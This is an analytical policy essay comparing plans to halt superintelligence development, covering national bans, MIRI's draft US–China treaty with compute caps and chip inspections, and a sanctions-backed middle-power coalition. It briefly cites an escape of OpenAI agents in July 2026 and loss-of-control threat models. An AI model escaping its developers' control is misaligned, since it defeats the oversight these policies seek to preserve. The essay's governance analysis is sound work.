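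Miotti argues that this opportunity will not last, because better algorithms and chips may shrink the resources needed for superintelligence until nobody can monitor them, possibly within a few years. This is a good reason to pass national laws without waiting for a treaty. It is also a problem for his plan, because countries would have to turn those laws into a treaty within the same few years.

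The hardest case is one in which China refuses to take part. Export controls and sanctions might slow Chinese developers, but Miotti conceded in the Future of Life Institute interview that forcing a nuclear power to stop is "quite tricky", and said governments should therefore try cooperation first. In his essay, he relies on the same argument as MIRI, that no state gains from a machine nobody controls. An American ban would at least show Chinese leaders that the US government believed this argument.

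### Keep the Future Human

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies, wants many of the same laws but orders the steps differently. His March 2025 essay, *Keep the Future Human*, proposes to "close the gates" to superintelligence and to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as systems that are at once highly capable, general and autonomous. ControlAI counts a ban in any country as progress, but Aguirre's chapter on implementation, *How to not build AGI*, treats a ban on superintelligence as mainly an international matter, because a developer can usually get around a local prohibition by moving.

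His first step is for at least the United States and China to decide, each for its own reasons, not to build superintelligence. They and other countries would then make an agreement to assure each that its rivals are not cheating. He expects governments to make that first decision only after intense public education or a serious AI-caused disaster. The plan is national-first because each power decides before the agreement exists, but it depends on two governments, and a law in Canada or Britain contributes only indirectly.

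Aguirre would start with different domestic measures. He would first make developers strictly liable for harm from the most dangerous systems, so they would have to pay even if nobody could prove negligence, and in some cases executives would face criminal charges. Legislators can clarify liability quickly because courts do not need detailed technical standards to apply it. He hopes that companies facing these penalties would choose not to build AGI until they could control it. Licensing would come later because a new regulator takes longer to set up and the industry would fight it.

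Under Aguirre's plan, countries that host AI systems would cap the computation behind any model's output at 10<sup>27</sup> operations, and its running speed at 10<sup>20</sup> operations per second. The first cap is 100 times the level at which ControlAI would require a license, but no regulator could waive it for an individual company. Aguirre would build part of the enforcement into the chips, which could report their location, block connections to unapproved chips, or stop working when a permit ran out. This would require cooperation from only a handful of large companies, and enforcement would fall mainly to the few countries where those companies make chips or run data centers.

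### What a ban does where nobody builds frontier AI

A ban outside the United States and China would initially stop very little frontier work. Britain is a partial exception because Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London. A British ban on AI systems that improve other AI systems would affect researchers there, but Google could move much of the work to California.

The most direct benefit would come only if the United States later halted, which other countries' laws cannot bring about by themselves. American developers would then look for somewhere else to continue, and laws already in force in other countries with many AI chips would rule out the obvious places to move. By this measure, a ban in the United Arab Emirates, which is building very large data centers, would be worth more than a ban in a country with more diplomatic influence but fewer chips.

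Supporters defend these bans mostly by arguing that they would influence other governments, partly by setting a precedent. Miotti and colleagues argue that repeating a success is much easier than achieving it the first time, because each lawmaker who takes a public position makes it safer for the next one to do so, including in other countries. The growth of the British campaign fits this argument, but it is evidence only about signatures. A law that costs a government money and antagonizes the AI industry may spread much less easily.

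Market access gives a country some power over foreign companies. ControlAI's licenses would cover those who run or adapt models as well as those who train them, so a country could block products that broke its rules. That threat would be serious from the European Union but minor from a small country. A company could still give up the market and keep training. Anthropic, for example, stayed at the frontier despite the American export order of June 2026. A lasting loss of the European market would cost a developer far more than that order did, but a company that expected to build superintelligence might still accept it.

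A country can also use its diplomatic weight, and Britain has the best record of doing so. In 2023 it hosted the first AI safety summit, where 28 governments agreed to act on AI development that posed severe risks. The company commitments that resulted are still voluntary, which shows the limits of what even a good host can achieve without the agreement of the country where most of the companies are based. A domestic ban would make a host more credible, but perhaps not by much, because American and Chinese negotiators would know how little the host had given up.

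### Enforcement and incentives

ControlAI's plan is much more detailed about what a law should contain than about why a reluctant government would pass it and keep enforcing it. In *Red Teaming A Narrow Path*, a critique written for a policy exercise about ControlAI's proposals, Giftson (2025) examined all six Phase 0 policies and concluded that states need more incentives to sign the treaty. GUARD is meant to supply some, but only in Phase 1. A government would give up its most advanced AI work immediately in return for a share in research that a future laboratory might prove safe.

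The campaign also has no obvious way to influence China from within. Miotti and colleagues prioritize the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, because these are the most powerful countries they are confident they can influence democratically. Briefing legislators and mobilizing voters makes sense in Ottawa or London, but not in Beijing, where the Communist Party's leadership would make the decision. Other countries could put pressure on China if enough of them passed laws, but ControlAI does not specify how many laws, or whose, would be enough to begin negotiating a treaty.

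Even a willing Chinese government could not simply copy the model law, because the law relies on an independent regulator. Chinese regulators answer to the state and the Party, and local officials often protect companies that bring their region growth. During the clean-air campaign of the 2010s, some local governments under-reported pollution until Beijing sent its own inspectors. Officials might protect a leading local AI company in the same way. China's civilian nuclear industry is a better example to follow. Its regulators are not independent either, but they are competent, and the IAEA inspects Chinese facilities alongside them. A law suited to China would probably rely less on an independent regulator and more on outside inspection, which requires an agreement with other countries.

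## A United States–China agreement first

Foreign inspectors can enter Chinese data centers only with Beijing's consent, and Beijing would almost certainly want the same access in return. Bilateral-first plans therefore begin with a deal between the US and Chinese governments. The most detailed is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues wrote for MIRI in November 2025. It has fifteen articles with commentary, and appendices on what governments could do now and how they might move toward signing. MIRI has also argued in The Hill that the US government should lead in coordinating a global halt, according to its newsletter *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026). That would mean organizing a joint halt rather than stopping alone.

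### The case for starting with two countries

If only cautious countries halt, the others will continue, and Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would gain only about six months. A joint halt would probably gain a couple of years, which the two governments could use to get everyone else to join or to hold them back. They would be well placed to do so because they have most of the world's AI computing power, and most other governments depend on at least one of them for trade or security.

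A joint halt also deals with the problem that Sanders and Casar leave open, because neither government has to stop in the hope that the other will follow. Each can make inspection of the other a condition of its own halt. The United States would still give up its lead, but China could not use the time to pull ahead.

Two countries can also conclude and amend an agreement more easily than thirty can. In MIRI's summary, none of the fifteen articles sets a condition for entry into force. Two parties have little need for one, since the agreement could become binding as soon as both consented.

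Some people outside MIRI favor the same order. Singer (2026), who co-directs the China AI program at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, argues that some safety measures, such as better physical security at biological laboratories, have to apply worldwide, but that the United States and China must build the foundation for everyone else. Singer was writing about AI diplomacy in general, however, so the argument supports talks more strongly than it supports a halt.

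### Why rivals might cooperate

Each government would still need a reason to accept a burdensome agreement with its main rival. MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) draws an analogy to wartime alliances between rivals. Athens and Sparta fought Persia together, the Chinese Communists and Nationalists suspended their civil war to resist Japan, and Churchill, a lifelong anti-communist, sided with the Soviet Union as soon as Germany invaded it. In this analogy, superintelligence is the common enemy, and the United States and China can remain rivals in everything else while they keep anyone from building it.

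MIRI prefers this comparison to the more usual one with nuclear nonproliferation, which mostly aims to keep weapons away from terrorists and additional states while the great powers keep theirs. A halt would stop the great powers too, before any of them had the technology. The comparison with war also gives some idea of how much countries will spend when they feel threatened. At its peak, World War II cost the United States more than 40% of its annual GDP, and MIRI expects a halt to cost far less.

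These examples are good evidence that deep hostility does not rule out cooperation. But in most of them, the enemy had already attacked at least one of the allies by the time they cooperated, and an AI that had reached the equivalent point might be impossible to stop. MIRI concedes that people could dispute whether the threat is clear, external or even beatable, but answers that it will become clearer with time, hopefully soon enough to act. The argument does not depend on both governments being certain. The essay considers it plausible that one would be fairly confident that superintelligence would kill everyone, while the other would have enough doubt to hesitate.

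Wartime coalitions also tend to break up once the danger has passed, which could be a problem for a halt that lasts decades. If the halt worked, nobody would ever see the danger it prevented, and each new government would have to decide again whether it was worth maintaining.

### Who would be in charge

The draft defines ASI as any AI with enough superhuman ability to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. Since nobody can test for this ability, the draft presumes that any unauthorized development beyond its limits is an attempt to build ASI. Inspectors would then only have to show that a developer broke a limit, not that it intended to build ASI.

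An Executive Council would set policy, adopt the budget and approve challenge inspections, which are short-notice visits to suspicious sites. Its only members at first would be the United States and China, and it would act by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body would track chips, coordinate inspections and update definitions day to day. In an emergency its director-general could change the training limits immediately, but the change would lapse after thirty days unless the council approved it. Either country could veto any of the Technical Body's decisions.

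The vetoes make the agreement easier to sign, because neither country can be outvoted. They also make the limits hard to loosen under commercial pressure, since both governments would have to agree. But they weaken enforcement between the two countries. If challenge inspections need consensus, either country could apparently block an inspection of its own territory. The draft partly makes up for this by giving inspectors continuing access to declared data centers and by having each government use its own spies and satellites to check on the other.

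### Limits on training

Anyone could train a model with less than 10<sup>22</sup> FLOP without asking permission. A run at that limit takes about a week on 16 H100 chips, so hobbyists would be unlikely to exceed it by accident.

For training runs between 10<sup>22</sup> and 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, developers would have to submit their code, their data and an estimate of the computation, and use only methods on an approved list. Inspectors from both the United States and China would have to be on site and approve the run in writing. This rule would apply in every member country, so a French laboratory would need an American and a Chinese signature to train a model well below the current frontier.

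Training above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP would be illegal, although the technical body could make exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine. A lower cap of 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP would apply to further training of models that predate the agreement. By mid-2025, developers had trained 50 to 100 models above the main cap, and anybody can download many of them. Governments cannot take back the downloadable models, but they can stop people from making large improvements to them.

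Scher and colleagues put the main cap slightly below the scale of near-frontier models of August 2025 to leave some room for better methods, but that room may be small. Their figure of a threefold yearly gain from better methods could be far too low, since a December 2025 post on MIRI's technical governance blog suggests that the yearly gain might be as high as 60-fold when catching up with existing models. At that rate, a model that takes 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would fit under the cap in about seven months instead of two years, and the technical body would have to keep lowering the cap to preserve its effect.

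### Finding the chips

To enforce a training cap, inspectors need to know where the chips are. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. Each country would have 120 days after the agreement takes effect to find, register and consolidate these clusters. Large data centers could stay where they are, remain privately owned and keep running existing models. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips to a larger site.

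Officials would start with the largest clusters, which are the easiest to find and could do damage the fastest. The deadlines roughly match how long a cluster of each size would take to reach the cap with its chips running at full speed.

| Cluster size, in H100-equivalents | Time to reach 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP | Target for registering it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Under 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 |
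| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

The smallest clusters are a weak point. The main text gives countries 120 days to register everything above the limit, but the appendix that sets out the schedule gives them until the second year for clusters near 16 chips. An illegal training run would take one such cluster two years, so the delay would be tolerable if each worked alone, but many working together could finish much faster.

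Partly for that reason, the draft also restricts research into decentralized training. It places the same restrictions on research into better AI chips and into methods that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train. The technical body would monitor or ban such work, but narrow applications such as medical diagnosis and industrial automation would stay legal. As a precedent, Scher and colleagues cite American nuclear law, under which some information is secret from the moment someone thinks of it.

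Nobody has yet specified in detail which research would be permitted and which restricted. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) examines how inspectors could check compliance, but deliberately leaves open what the restrictions should cover. American and Chinese negotiators would have to decide this, and might find it harder than agreeing on a limit to the number of operations. A ban that is too narrow lets progress continue on fewer chips, while one that is too broad could stop a good deal of harmless computer science.

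### How other states would join

The draft gives other countries strong reasons to join. Only members could own large AI clusters or make AI chips, and they would deny non-members both the chips and the equipment to make them. Members could keep using existing AI in monitored data centers. Any country that refused to join and tried to build ASI would face sanctions and, as a last resort, sabotage or military strikes on the facilities involved. Leaving would require twelve months' notice, and the departing country would have to give up or disable its large clusters in that time.

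New members would have little say in return. The council could admit other powerful states, but ordinary members could only suggest amendments, which would take effect once the council agreed. Taiwan is a special difficulty because it makes most of the world's AI chips and China does not recognize it as a state. Scher and colleagues suggest following the example of nuclear inspections, which Taiwan accepts through an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA even though it is not a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

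China may not want a two-country agreement either. MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official statements as evidence that China would engage. In July 2026, Xi Jinping called for measures to "forestall loss of control" over AI and for a "consensus-based global governance framework". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang said in 2025 that China was ready to discuss robust rules under the United Nations. These statements show that senior officials take the danger seriously, at least in public. But no official quoted in the collection offers to stop training, and the framework they describe is much broader than a bilateral deal.

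### From a declaration to a binding limit

Scher and colleagues do not expect the two governments to adopt all this at once. They sketch six stages in an appendix, which they call "a hypothetical scenario rather than a recommendation". Arms-control agreements have often grown this way, from exchanges of information to limits each side can check.

In the first stage, the two leaders issue a joint declaration promising not to use AI for certain purposes and not to be the first to launch AI-driven cyberattacks against power grids, hospitals, banks or elections. This would extend the November 2024 agreement between Xi and President Biden to keep AI from controlling nuclear weapons. Both governments also begin tracking chips and AI research at home, disclose a limited part of what they find, and fund work on verification.

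The second stage sets up secure channels between senior AI and cybersecurity officials, so that neither side mistakes a sudden advance in AI for preparation for an attack. Once a year, each government confidentially tells the other what its most consequential AI systems can do, what hardware they run on, and where the data centers are. Model weights and algorithms stay secret. The governments also notify each other before training runs and deployments above an agreed size. Other countries begin making voluntary disclosures in the same format, which would make joining later easier.

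In the third stage, the United States and China negotiate the training cap, the consolidation of chips and the research limits, and test ways to check how chips are used. They and other countries may make some safety commitments along the way. The agreement takes effect in the fourth stage, when the ban on large training runs first binds anyone. The fifth stage is for solving the problems that make superintelligence dangerous, and in the sixth the world builds it with those solutions in place.

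Until the fourth stage, American and Chinese companies could train models of any size. Each government would know more about what companies in both countries were doing, but neither would have promised to stop them. The stages have no dates, and no particular event moves the countries from one to the next. Scher and colleagues expect governments to take more demanding steps as political will grows. A government that wanted to delay could stay in the second stage for years and still say it was cooperating.

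### What Washington could do at home

Another appendix lists measures the United States could take without waiting for China. AI companies would share important developments confidentially with senior officials. A government team would assess American and foreign models, identify important milestones, and plan a response before anyone reaches them. The White House would take charge of AI strategy, and one agency would study what advanced AI means for national security, including its ability to speed up its own development.

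Other items on the list prepare for inspections. Officials would map data centers and smuggling routes, fund trials of verification using satellite images, and develop chips that can report their location and the kind of computation they are running. They would also set up hotlines with Beijing and avoid building secret data centers, because these would make any later agreement harder to trust.

Preparations would intensify shortly before the agreement takes effect. By then, both governments should be monitoring every cluster above 1,000 H100s. They would train inspectors and prepare buildings for relocated chips. Companies could install tamper-proof cameras and devices that limit data flow between chips, so that on the first day inspectors would only have to check the equipment.

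None of these preparatory steps would halt frontier AI development. They require very little of American companies compared with the Sanders–Casar bill, and a President who rejects a halt could still adopt many of them for ordinary security reasons. This makes them fairly realistic, but it also means Beijing could learn little from their adoption about whether Washington intended to stop.

### An earlier draft and a leaders' deal

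The website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* has an earlier version of MIRI's text, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. This draft has the same training thresholds and cluster limit as the November version but gives much more power to an international agency. The agency's 15-member council would consist of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected states. A majority could order a challenge inspection, and neither the United States nor China could veto it. That would improve enforcement but probably make the treaty harder to negotiate. The November version leaves more of the checking to the two governments, which already have the intelligence services to do it.

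In a footnote to the earlier version, its drafters accept that governments may prefer smaller first steps that preserve the option of shutting down AI research later. They recommend against this because they think the situation is already out of hand and may not become any clearer before it is too late. MIRI would like both countries to go straight to the halt, so the six stages are best understood as a fallback for governments that are not ready to stop.

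The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI also wants a United States–China deal, but puts nearly all its effort into persuading Trump. It is named after the failed American proposal of 1946 to place nuclear technology under international control. The coalition's president, Rufo Guerreschi, argues that a treaty signed by a hundred other countries would not matter without the United States and China, and that the decision is "all in the hands of two men". Since Xi has repeatedly called for global AI governance, Guerreschi concludes that the critical question is whether Trump can be persuaded.

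The Coalition for a Baruch Plan for AI has profiled people who might influence Trump, including JD Vance, Steve Bannon, Elon Musk and Sam Altman, and hopes they will champion a treaty that prevents ASI without concentrating power. The coalition says on its funding page that it has held private consultations in Washington and raised $70,000 so far. It is a small operation, with ten member organizations and a volunteer president.

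A deal between leaders could be much faster than going through six stages. A President can conclude some agreements alone, and Trump likes to make them. But the plan has no interim measures, so development would continue unchanged until the deal, and Congress would probably still have to pass a law to bind American companies. Trump's September speech to the United Nations suggests that efforts to persuade him have not worked so far. Guerreschi may also be too confident about Xi, because Xi's calls for governance are compatible with many agreements weaker than a halt.

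The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, has proposed a United States–China deal in its "AI 2040" roadmap, which Lawfare describes as a plan for both countries to become extremely open about their AI research to avoid a race. In this scenario, the countries reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040, according to *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026). The deal would allow six years of development after signing, whereas MIRI's agreement would ban large training runs as soon as it took effect.

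### Development while the talks go on

The main objection to the staged path is that AI keeps improving while the governments learn to trust each other. The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the START I nuclear treaty intermittently for nine years before signing it in 1991, and it took another three years to enter into force. The draft borrows many of its procedures from START I, but if a halt took as long, AI would be much more advanced by the time it began.

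Scher and colleagues themselves give many of these arguments when they explain why governments should not put off a pause. Nobody can reliably predict when a model will become dangerous. The number of chips that governments would have to find keeps growing, and governments that come to see AI as decisive may start building secret facilities. Once someone has trained a dangerous system, a cap on training no longer contains it, so governments must also control its use. The same goes for systems that can do much of the work of AI research, since they could find methods that need fewer chips. If METR is right that AI is already speeding up research at Anthropic, this problem has begun, and an agreement that lets companies keep running their existing models may already be too permissive.

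Slow negotiations could also encourage companies to rush their training. The draft lets owners keep using models they trained before it took effect, so a company that expected a cap would have reason to finish its largest model first. Its government might privately approve, because the country with the best model on that date would keep an advantage throughout the halt. The temptation to advance would remain after signing. In the game-theoretic model in *Agreements Have a Clock*, a pause leaves both countries better off, but each still has an incentive to advance secretly.

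MIRI replies that political will for a policy is often lacking "right up until it suddenly isn't." On this view, the early stages are worth taking because they leave both countries ready to move quickly. If a crisis frightened them into acting, they could skip the remaining stages and use the registers, inspectors and draft text they already had. This seems right about the preparations. For example, engineers may need two to five years to develop secure monitoring features for chips, and a crisis would not shorten that to a few weeks.

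It is less clear that a crisis would produce the political will for an agreement. The escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026 was close to the kind of near miss MIRI had in mind, yet neither the United States nor China limited training afterward. In August, MIRI's technical governance team published a framework for predicting which warnings would lead to an effective response, so the team evidently does not assume that every warning would.

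A bilateral plan also needs two governments to change their positions at about the same time, while a national ban needs only one to do so. The same event could move both governments, especially if it hurt people in both countries, but Chinese officials might see an accident at an American company mainly as a chance to catch up. MIRI's staged path gives the two governments a way to share what they know about such an accident, but it doesn't oblige either to stop training afterward.

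## A coalition of other countries first

In late 2025, Amadori, Alfour, Miotti and Behrens proposed a way for other governments to act without waiting for Washington and Beijing to agree. Middle powers would sign a binding agreement to keep anyone, including the superpowers, from developing ASI. They would enforce it on countries outside the agreement with trade restrictions, sanctions and, in extreme cases, force. Miotti also leads ControlAI's campaign for national laws, but this plan is treaty-first because nobody would have to stop anything until enough countries had signed.

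Scholars disagree about which states count as middle powers, as *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) notes. The definition matters little here, since even a superpower could join the coalition.

### Why middle powers might act

Amadori and colleagues set out the motive in an earlier paper, *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development*. They argue that once AI does most of the work of AI research, the country with the best AI will improve its AI the fastest, so its lead will grow until it can overpower everyone else. Unless an agreement stops the race, they expect it to end with one superpower dominant, people losing control of AI, or a major war started by a superpower that was falling behind.

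A middle power has little chance of winning such a race. Five American companies are expected to make more than $700 billion in capital investments this year, much of it in AI infrastructure, according to Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026). In July the European Union invited bids for up to seven large AI data centers, backed by at most €10 billion of public money.

A middle power acting alone also cannot force a superpower to stop. It can still ally with one, a strategy Amadori and colleagues call the "Vassal's Wager". This succeeds only if the patron wins the race, keeps control of its AI, avoids a devastating war, and then respects the independence of an ally it no longer needs. The middle power has almost no influence over any of this.

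The argument is strongest if the race is winner-take-all. If progress levels off before AI can automate research, the future is harder to predict, as the paper accepts, and an ordinary alliance with the United States looks less reckless. Some people who expect superintelligence still advise middle powers to bargain. Forethought, a research organization, suggests that they secure access to frontier AI, build up industries such as robotics and semiconductors, and try to ensure that any superintelligence refuses to crush them. They would sacrifice much less by bargaining than by confronting a superpower. But bargaining would not help a government whose main fear is that the Americans or Chinese will lose control of the AI they build.

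### What members would agree to

The agreement would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population, or about 1.6 billion people. Until then, signing would commit a country only conditionally and require almost nothing of it. This would let governments show one another that they are willing to take part without immediately antagonizing a superpower. It would also spare them the cost of sanctions while the coalition is too small for sanctions to work.

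The drawback is that the agreement imposes no interim measures. If signatures stalled at 15%, every AI company could carry on as before, including those in countries that had signed.

Once the agreement was in force, members would accept inspections of their AI development, perhaps under the verification articles that Scher and colleagues drafted. They would control exports of AI hardware and software to non-members and restrict imports of AI services from them. Some arms-control treaties already treat non-members differently. The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, bars its members from selling certain chemicals to them.

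A country that pursued dangerous AI research outside the inspection system would face penalties that rose as the research became more dangerous. They would start with tighter export controls, then move to targeted sanctions, broad embargoes and finally complete economic isolation. The agreement would specify in advance which breach triggered each penalty, so outsiders would know the limits. All members would impose each penalty at the same time, which is meant to spread any retaliation across the coalition.

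Under the most drastic provision, the coalition would treat sufficiently dangerous AI research as equivalent to an armed attack. Members could then claim a right of self-defense and use force before the AI system was finished. Amadori and colleagues justify this by arguing that two nuclear powers can deter each other indefinitely because each can retaliate, while a country that falls behind in AI may never be able to.

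The legal basis for striking a non-member's data centers is weak. The United Nations Charter recognizes a right of self-defense "if an armed attack occurs", and governments have long disputed how far it covers attacks that have not happened yet. A training run is very different from the cases they usually dispute. Members could agree on their own reading of the Charter, but a country outside the agreement would not have to accept it, and would probably treat a strike as an act of war.

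### Who could meet the 20/20 condition

The condition is hard to meet because rich countries have much of the world's GDP but few of its people. The table adds up 2025 shares from the IMF's *Statistical Appendix* (2026), which adjusts GDP for price differences between countries.

| Signatories | Share of world GDP | Share of world population | Tests met |
|---|---|---|---|
| India, the euro area and the United Kingdom | 21.8% | 23.6% | Both |
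| All advanced economies except the United States | 24.8% | 9.6% | GDP only |
| The same, plus Brazil, Mexico, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia and South Africa | 31.7% | 18.2% | GDP only |
| Latin America, the Caribbean and sub-Saharan Africa | 10.7% | 23.0% | Population only |
| China and Brazil | 22.0% | 20.2% | Both |

India matters more than any other middle power, because it has 18.2% of the world's people. With India, the euro area and Britain on board, the agreement could start with 23 countries. Without India or China, the coalition would need several of the most populous developing countries, whose governments have many problems more pressing than superintelligence. (At market exchange rates, India's share of world GDP is less than half as large, so its partners would have to be richer.)

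China alone falls just short of both tests, with 19.6% of GDP and 17.5% of population, so it could bring the agreement into force with just Brazil as a partner. The United States would be unlikely to see that coalition as neutral.

The condition also leaves out the middle powers' best source of leverage, the supply chain for AI chips. Besides Taiwan's factories and the Dutch machines in them, Brookings points to South Korea's lead in the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips use, and to the wafers, materials and production equipment that Europe, Japan and South Korea supply. Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan could do more to slow frontier AI than the rest of the coalition combined, but they are far too small to activate the agreement. India, the euro area and Britain could activate it without Taiwan, South Korea or Japan, which would leave the coalition with only the Dutch part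 of the chain and some other European suppliers.

To get started and have much effect, a coalition would therefore need India for its population and East Asia for its chips. Even that might not be enough. MIRI argues that a halt can work without every country as long as the participating countries control advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. Middle powers have most of the factories, but American companies own most of the chips and dominate cloud computing.

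### How the superpowers are meant to come in

Amadori and colleagues expect the coalition to grow because each new member would leave the countries outside it with fewer suppliers and customers for AI hardware. Joining would restore normal trade in that hardware with a growing group of countries. The ozone treaty also restricted trade with non-members, although the restricted goods were far less valuable.

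They hope the superpowers will eventually prefer joining to racing. If China joined, for example, the United States would face sanctions from China as well as from the middle powers, and would no longer have a Chinese rival to beat. The same would apply to China if the United States joined first. Each would also know that the other could join at any time, which would give both a reason not to be last.

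This is probably the best idea in the plan, because it uses the rivalry between the United States and China to produce a halt. But it works only if the coalition is already large enough to influence them. The two countries together account for about 34% of world GDP by the IMF's measure, so a coalition that had just reached 20% would have a smaller economy than the two combined.

The pressure would also fall much harder on the United States than on China. American developers get their chips from Taiwan. Export controls already deny China much of the best chip-making equipment and many of the best chips, so it has less to lose from another embargo. Washington could reasonably conclude that the coalition was helping China, whatever its members intended.

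### Pressure on individual members

A superpower can threaten coalition members one at a time and offer each a good deal for leaving, rather than retaliate against the whole coalition. Brookings expects that even a modest effort by middle powers to build their own industrial AI could lead the United States to attach conditions to chip licenses, tighten cloud contracts, invoke its tariff powers over semiconductors or use security relationships to discourage participation. An agreement designed to stop American companies from building their most valuable products would provoke a much stronger reaction.

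Many of the likely members also rely on the United States for their defense, though they have begun to look for alternatives. News Times' *What middle powers fear about the Trump-Xi summit* (2026) describes arms and energy deals among them, including South Korean tanks for Poland and Japanese warships for Australia. These deals cannot replace an American security guarantee, least of all for Taiwan, which needs American support against China and makes the chips that matter most.

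Access to AI services is another weak point. The American export order of June 2026 led Anthropic to suspend two models for users everywhere, because it could not check users' nationalities in real time. Coalition members would have to expect similar orders. The agreement's own import restrictions would also cut them off from many foreign AI services. Brookings notes that general-purpose AI platforms are becoming embedded in companies, governments and hospitals. Members could keep running models they had downloaded, but most of those would be worse than the models their competitors abroad were using.

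Even countries that build their own AI depend on American hardware. Noetra, a Japanese project backed by 44 companies and organizations, plans to train its robotics models on about 27,500 Nvidia chips. American export rules also cover some chip-making equipment that foreign companies build with American technology, so the US government could interfere with the exports the coalition hoped to control.

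Leicht, in *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, praises the plan for honestly describing what such an effort would take, but calls it "an outright impossible sell" because it has no off-ramps and greatly rewards any member that defects. The chip supply chain partly answers the concern about defection. Making a chip requires Dutch machines, Japanese materials and Korean memory, so one defector could not restore the full supply if the others held firm. But Taiwanese factories could keep using the machines they already have for some time, so the plan would depend heavily on Taiwan in the short run.

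In an online discussion of the plan, one of its authors accepted that pressure on single members was a real problem and said the team had not had time to address it in the first version. The author suggested very heavy penalties for leaving. These might keep members in, but would also make governments more reluctant to sign. The author also said that members must be deeply convinced of the danger. A government that joined for superficial reasons would give way easily, while one that expected even the best outcome of the race to end its independence would be hard to bribe. This is plausible, but in a democracy one election could replace a convinced leader with somebody who preferred the trade deal.

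Leicht also thinks the attempt itself would do harm. If the plan became prominent, Americans would see the AI safety movement as trying to control their economy from abroad, and middle powers would see it as asking them to sacrifice their own interests. Leicht would prefer that safety advocates help these countries protect themselves against AI misuse and AI's economic effects.

### Competition from other coalitions

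The European Union, Japan and South Korea, which the plan needs most, have already joined Pax Silica, a 24-member American initiative to secure supply chains for AI, from minerals and chips to models. According to Brookings, Reuters obtained a draft State Department letter in August saying that signatories could not also belong to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The immediate target was a Chinese-led AI organization with 29 founding members, but the wording could also cover a coalition of middle powers. Reuters could not establish whether the State Department would send the letter.

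Other proposals would use the same countries' strengths to build AI. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (2025) recommends a joint program for advanced AI, modeled on the physics laboratory CERN and the aircraft maker Airbus. Brookings wants Europe, Japan and South Korea to pool their money and data for industrial AI, and says they should not use their place in the chip supply chain to pressure others. A finance minister will find it easier to defend a program meant to bring jobs and technology than an embargo.

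Middle powers can agree on AI without the superpowers, but so far only on much weaker measures than a halt. In early 2026, 40 states endorsed a document on military AI from a series of summits that middle powers had started. RSIS (2026), a Singaporean research institute, reports that neither the United States nor China supported it. More than 60 countries had endorsed the previous summit's document, which had American support. The Lowy Institute's *Middle powers talk big* similarly says that Canadian prime minister Mark Carney's call at Davos for middle-power unity met "willing ears but unwilling governments".

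Under the 20/20 condition, no country would have to bear the agreement's burdens alone, but some government would still have to invite the others and take the first criticism from Washington. Alfour, who co-wrote the plan, said in an online comment that a single G20 country could once have made banning ASI its priority, but that this kind of leadership now seems almost inconceivable.

### When sanctions stop working

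Amadori and colleagues admit that economic pressure works best early. Once a superpower believes ASI is within reach, it may accept enormous temporary losses for a chance at total victory, and even complete isolation might not stop it. One commenter estimated that this point comes two to five years before leaders expect ASI. Trump's September speech to the United Nations suggests the American government may already be thinking this way.

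An author replied that this is why the agreement includes a right of self-defense. The author argued that even in the worst cases, economic measures would slow the superpowers' programs and give middle powers time to prepare a military deterrent, which the author thought had a good chance of working. The argument about economic measures is reasonable, because an embargo on new chips would hurt even a determined developer, although the chips already in its data centers would keep running. The success of a military deterrent is much more doubtful. Britain, France and India have nuclear weapons, but an American president might not believe that any of them would risk a nuclear war over a training run.

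Timing is another difficulty. Leicht accepts that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage. He thinks using it would be "economically suicidal", but that they might feel they had no other choice if the next few years went badly. By then AI would be more advanced and a superpower more confident of winning, so a threat to use this leverage would be less likely to work by the time these governments were willing to make it.

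## Preparing the means to slow down first, then an emergency deal

Governments that would lose a lot by slowing AI down, as the middle powers would, may refuse to do it until something frightens them. Some policy experts and many employees of AI companies accept this and do not ask anyone to halt yet. They want governments to build the means to slow AI down beforehand, so that leaders could use them once frightened. In the most detailed version, the United States would restrain its own companies and make a deal with China within a few weeks. This puts the plan about halfway between national-first and treaty-first.

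### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, which the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz reproduces in full in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier*. The signatories write that their companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then be too fast for anyone to understand or control the results. Their only request is that the US government support international work on the technology and institutions needed to slow automated AI research.

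They do not ask anyone to pause or slow down now. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said "they don't want a pause", only the option of slowing down later with a third party's support (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

On the first day, 1,134 people signed, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI down*, and the programmer Simon Willison later gave the total as 1,324. The signatories include Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. Many signatories are senior, but they are a small part of their companies' staff. Mowshowitz quotes a count, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, in which 9.8% of Anthropic's staff signed, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9%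 of Google DeepMind's. The share of researchers who signed was probably higher, because those staff numbers also include sales and office workers.

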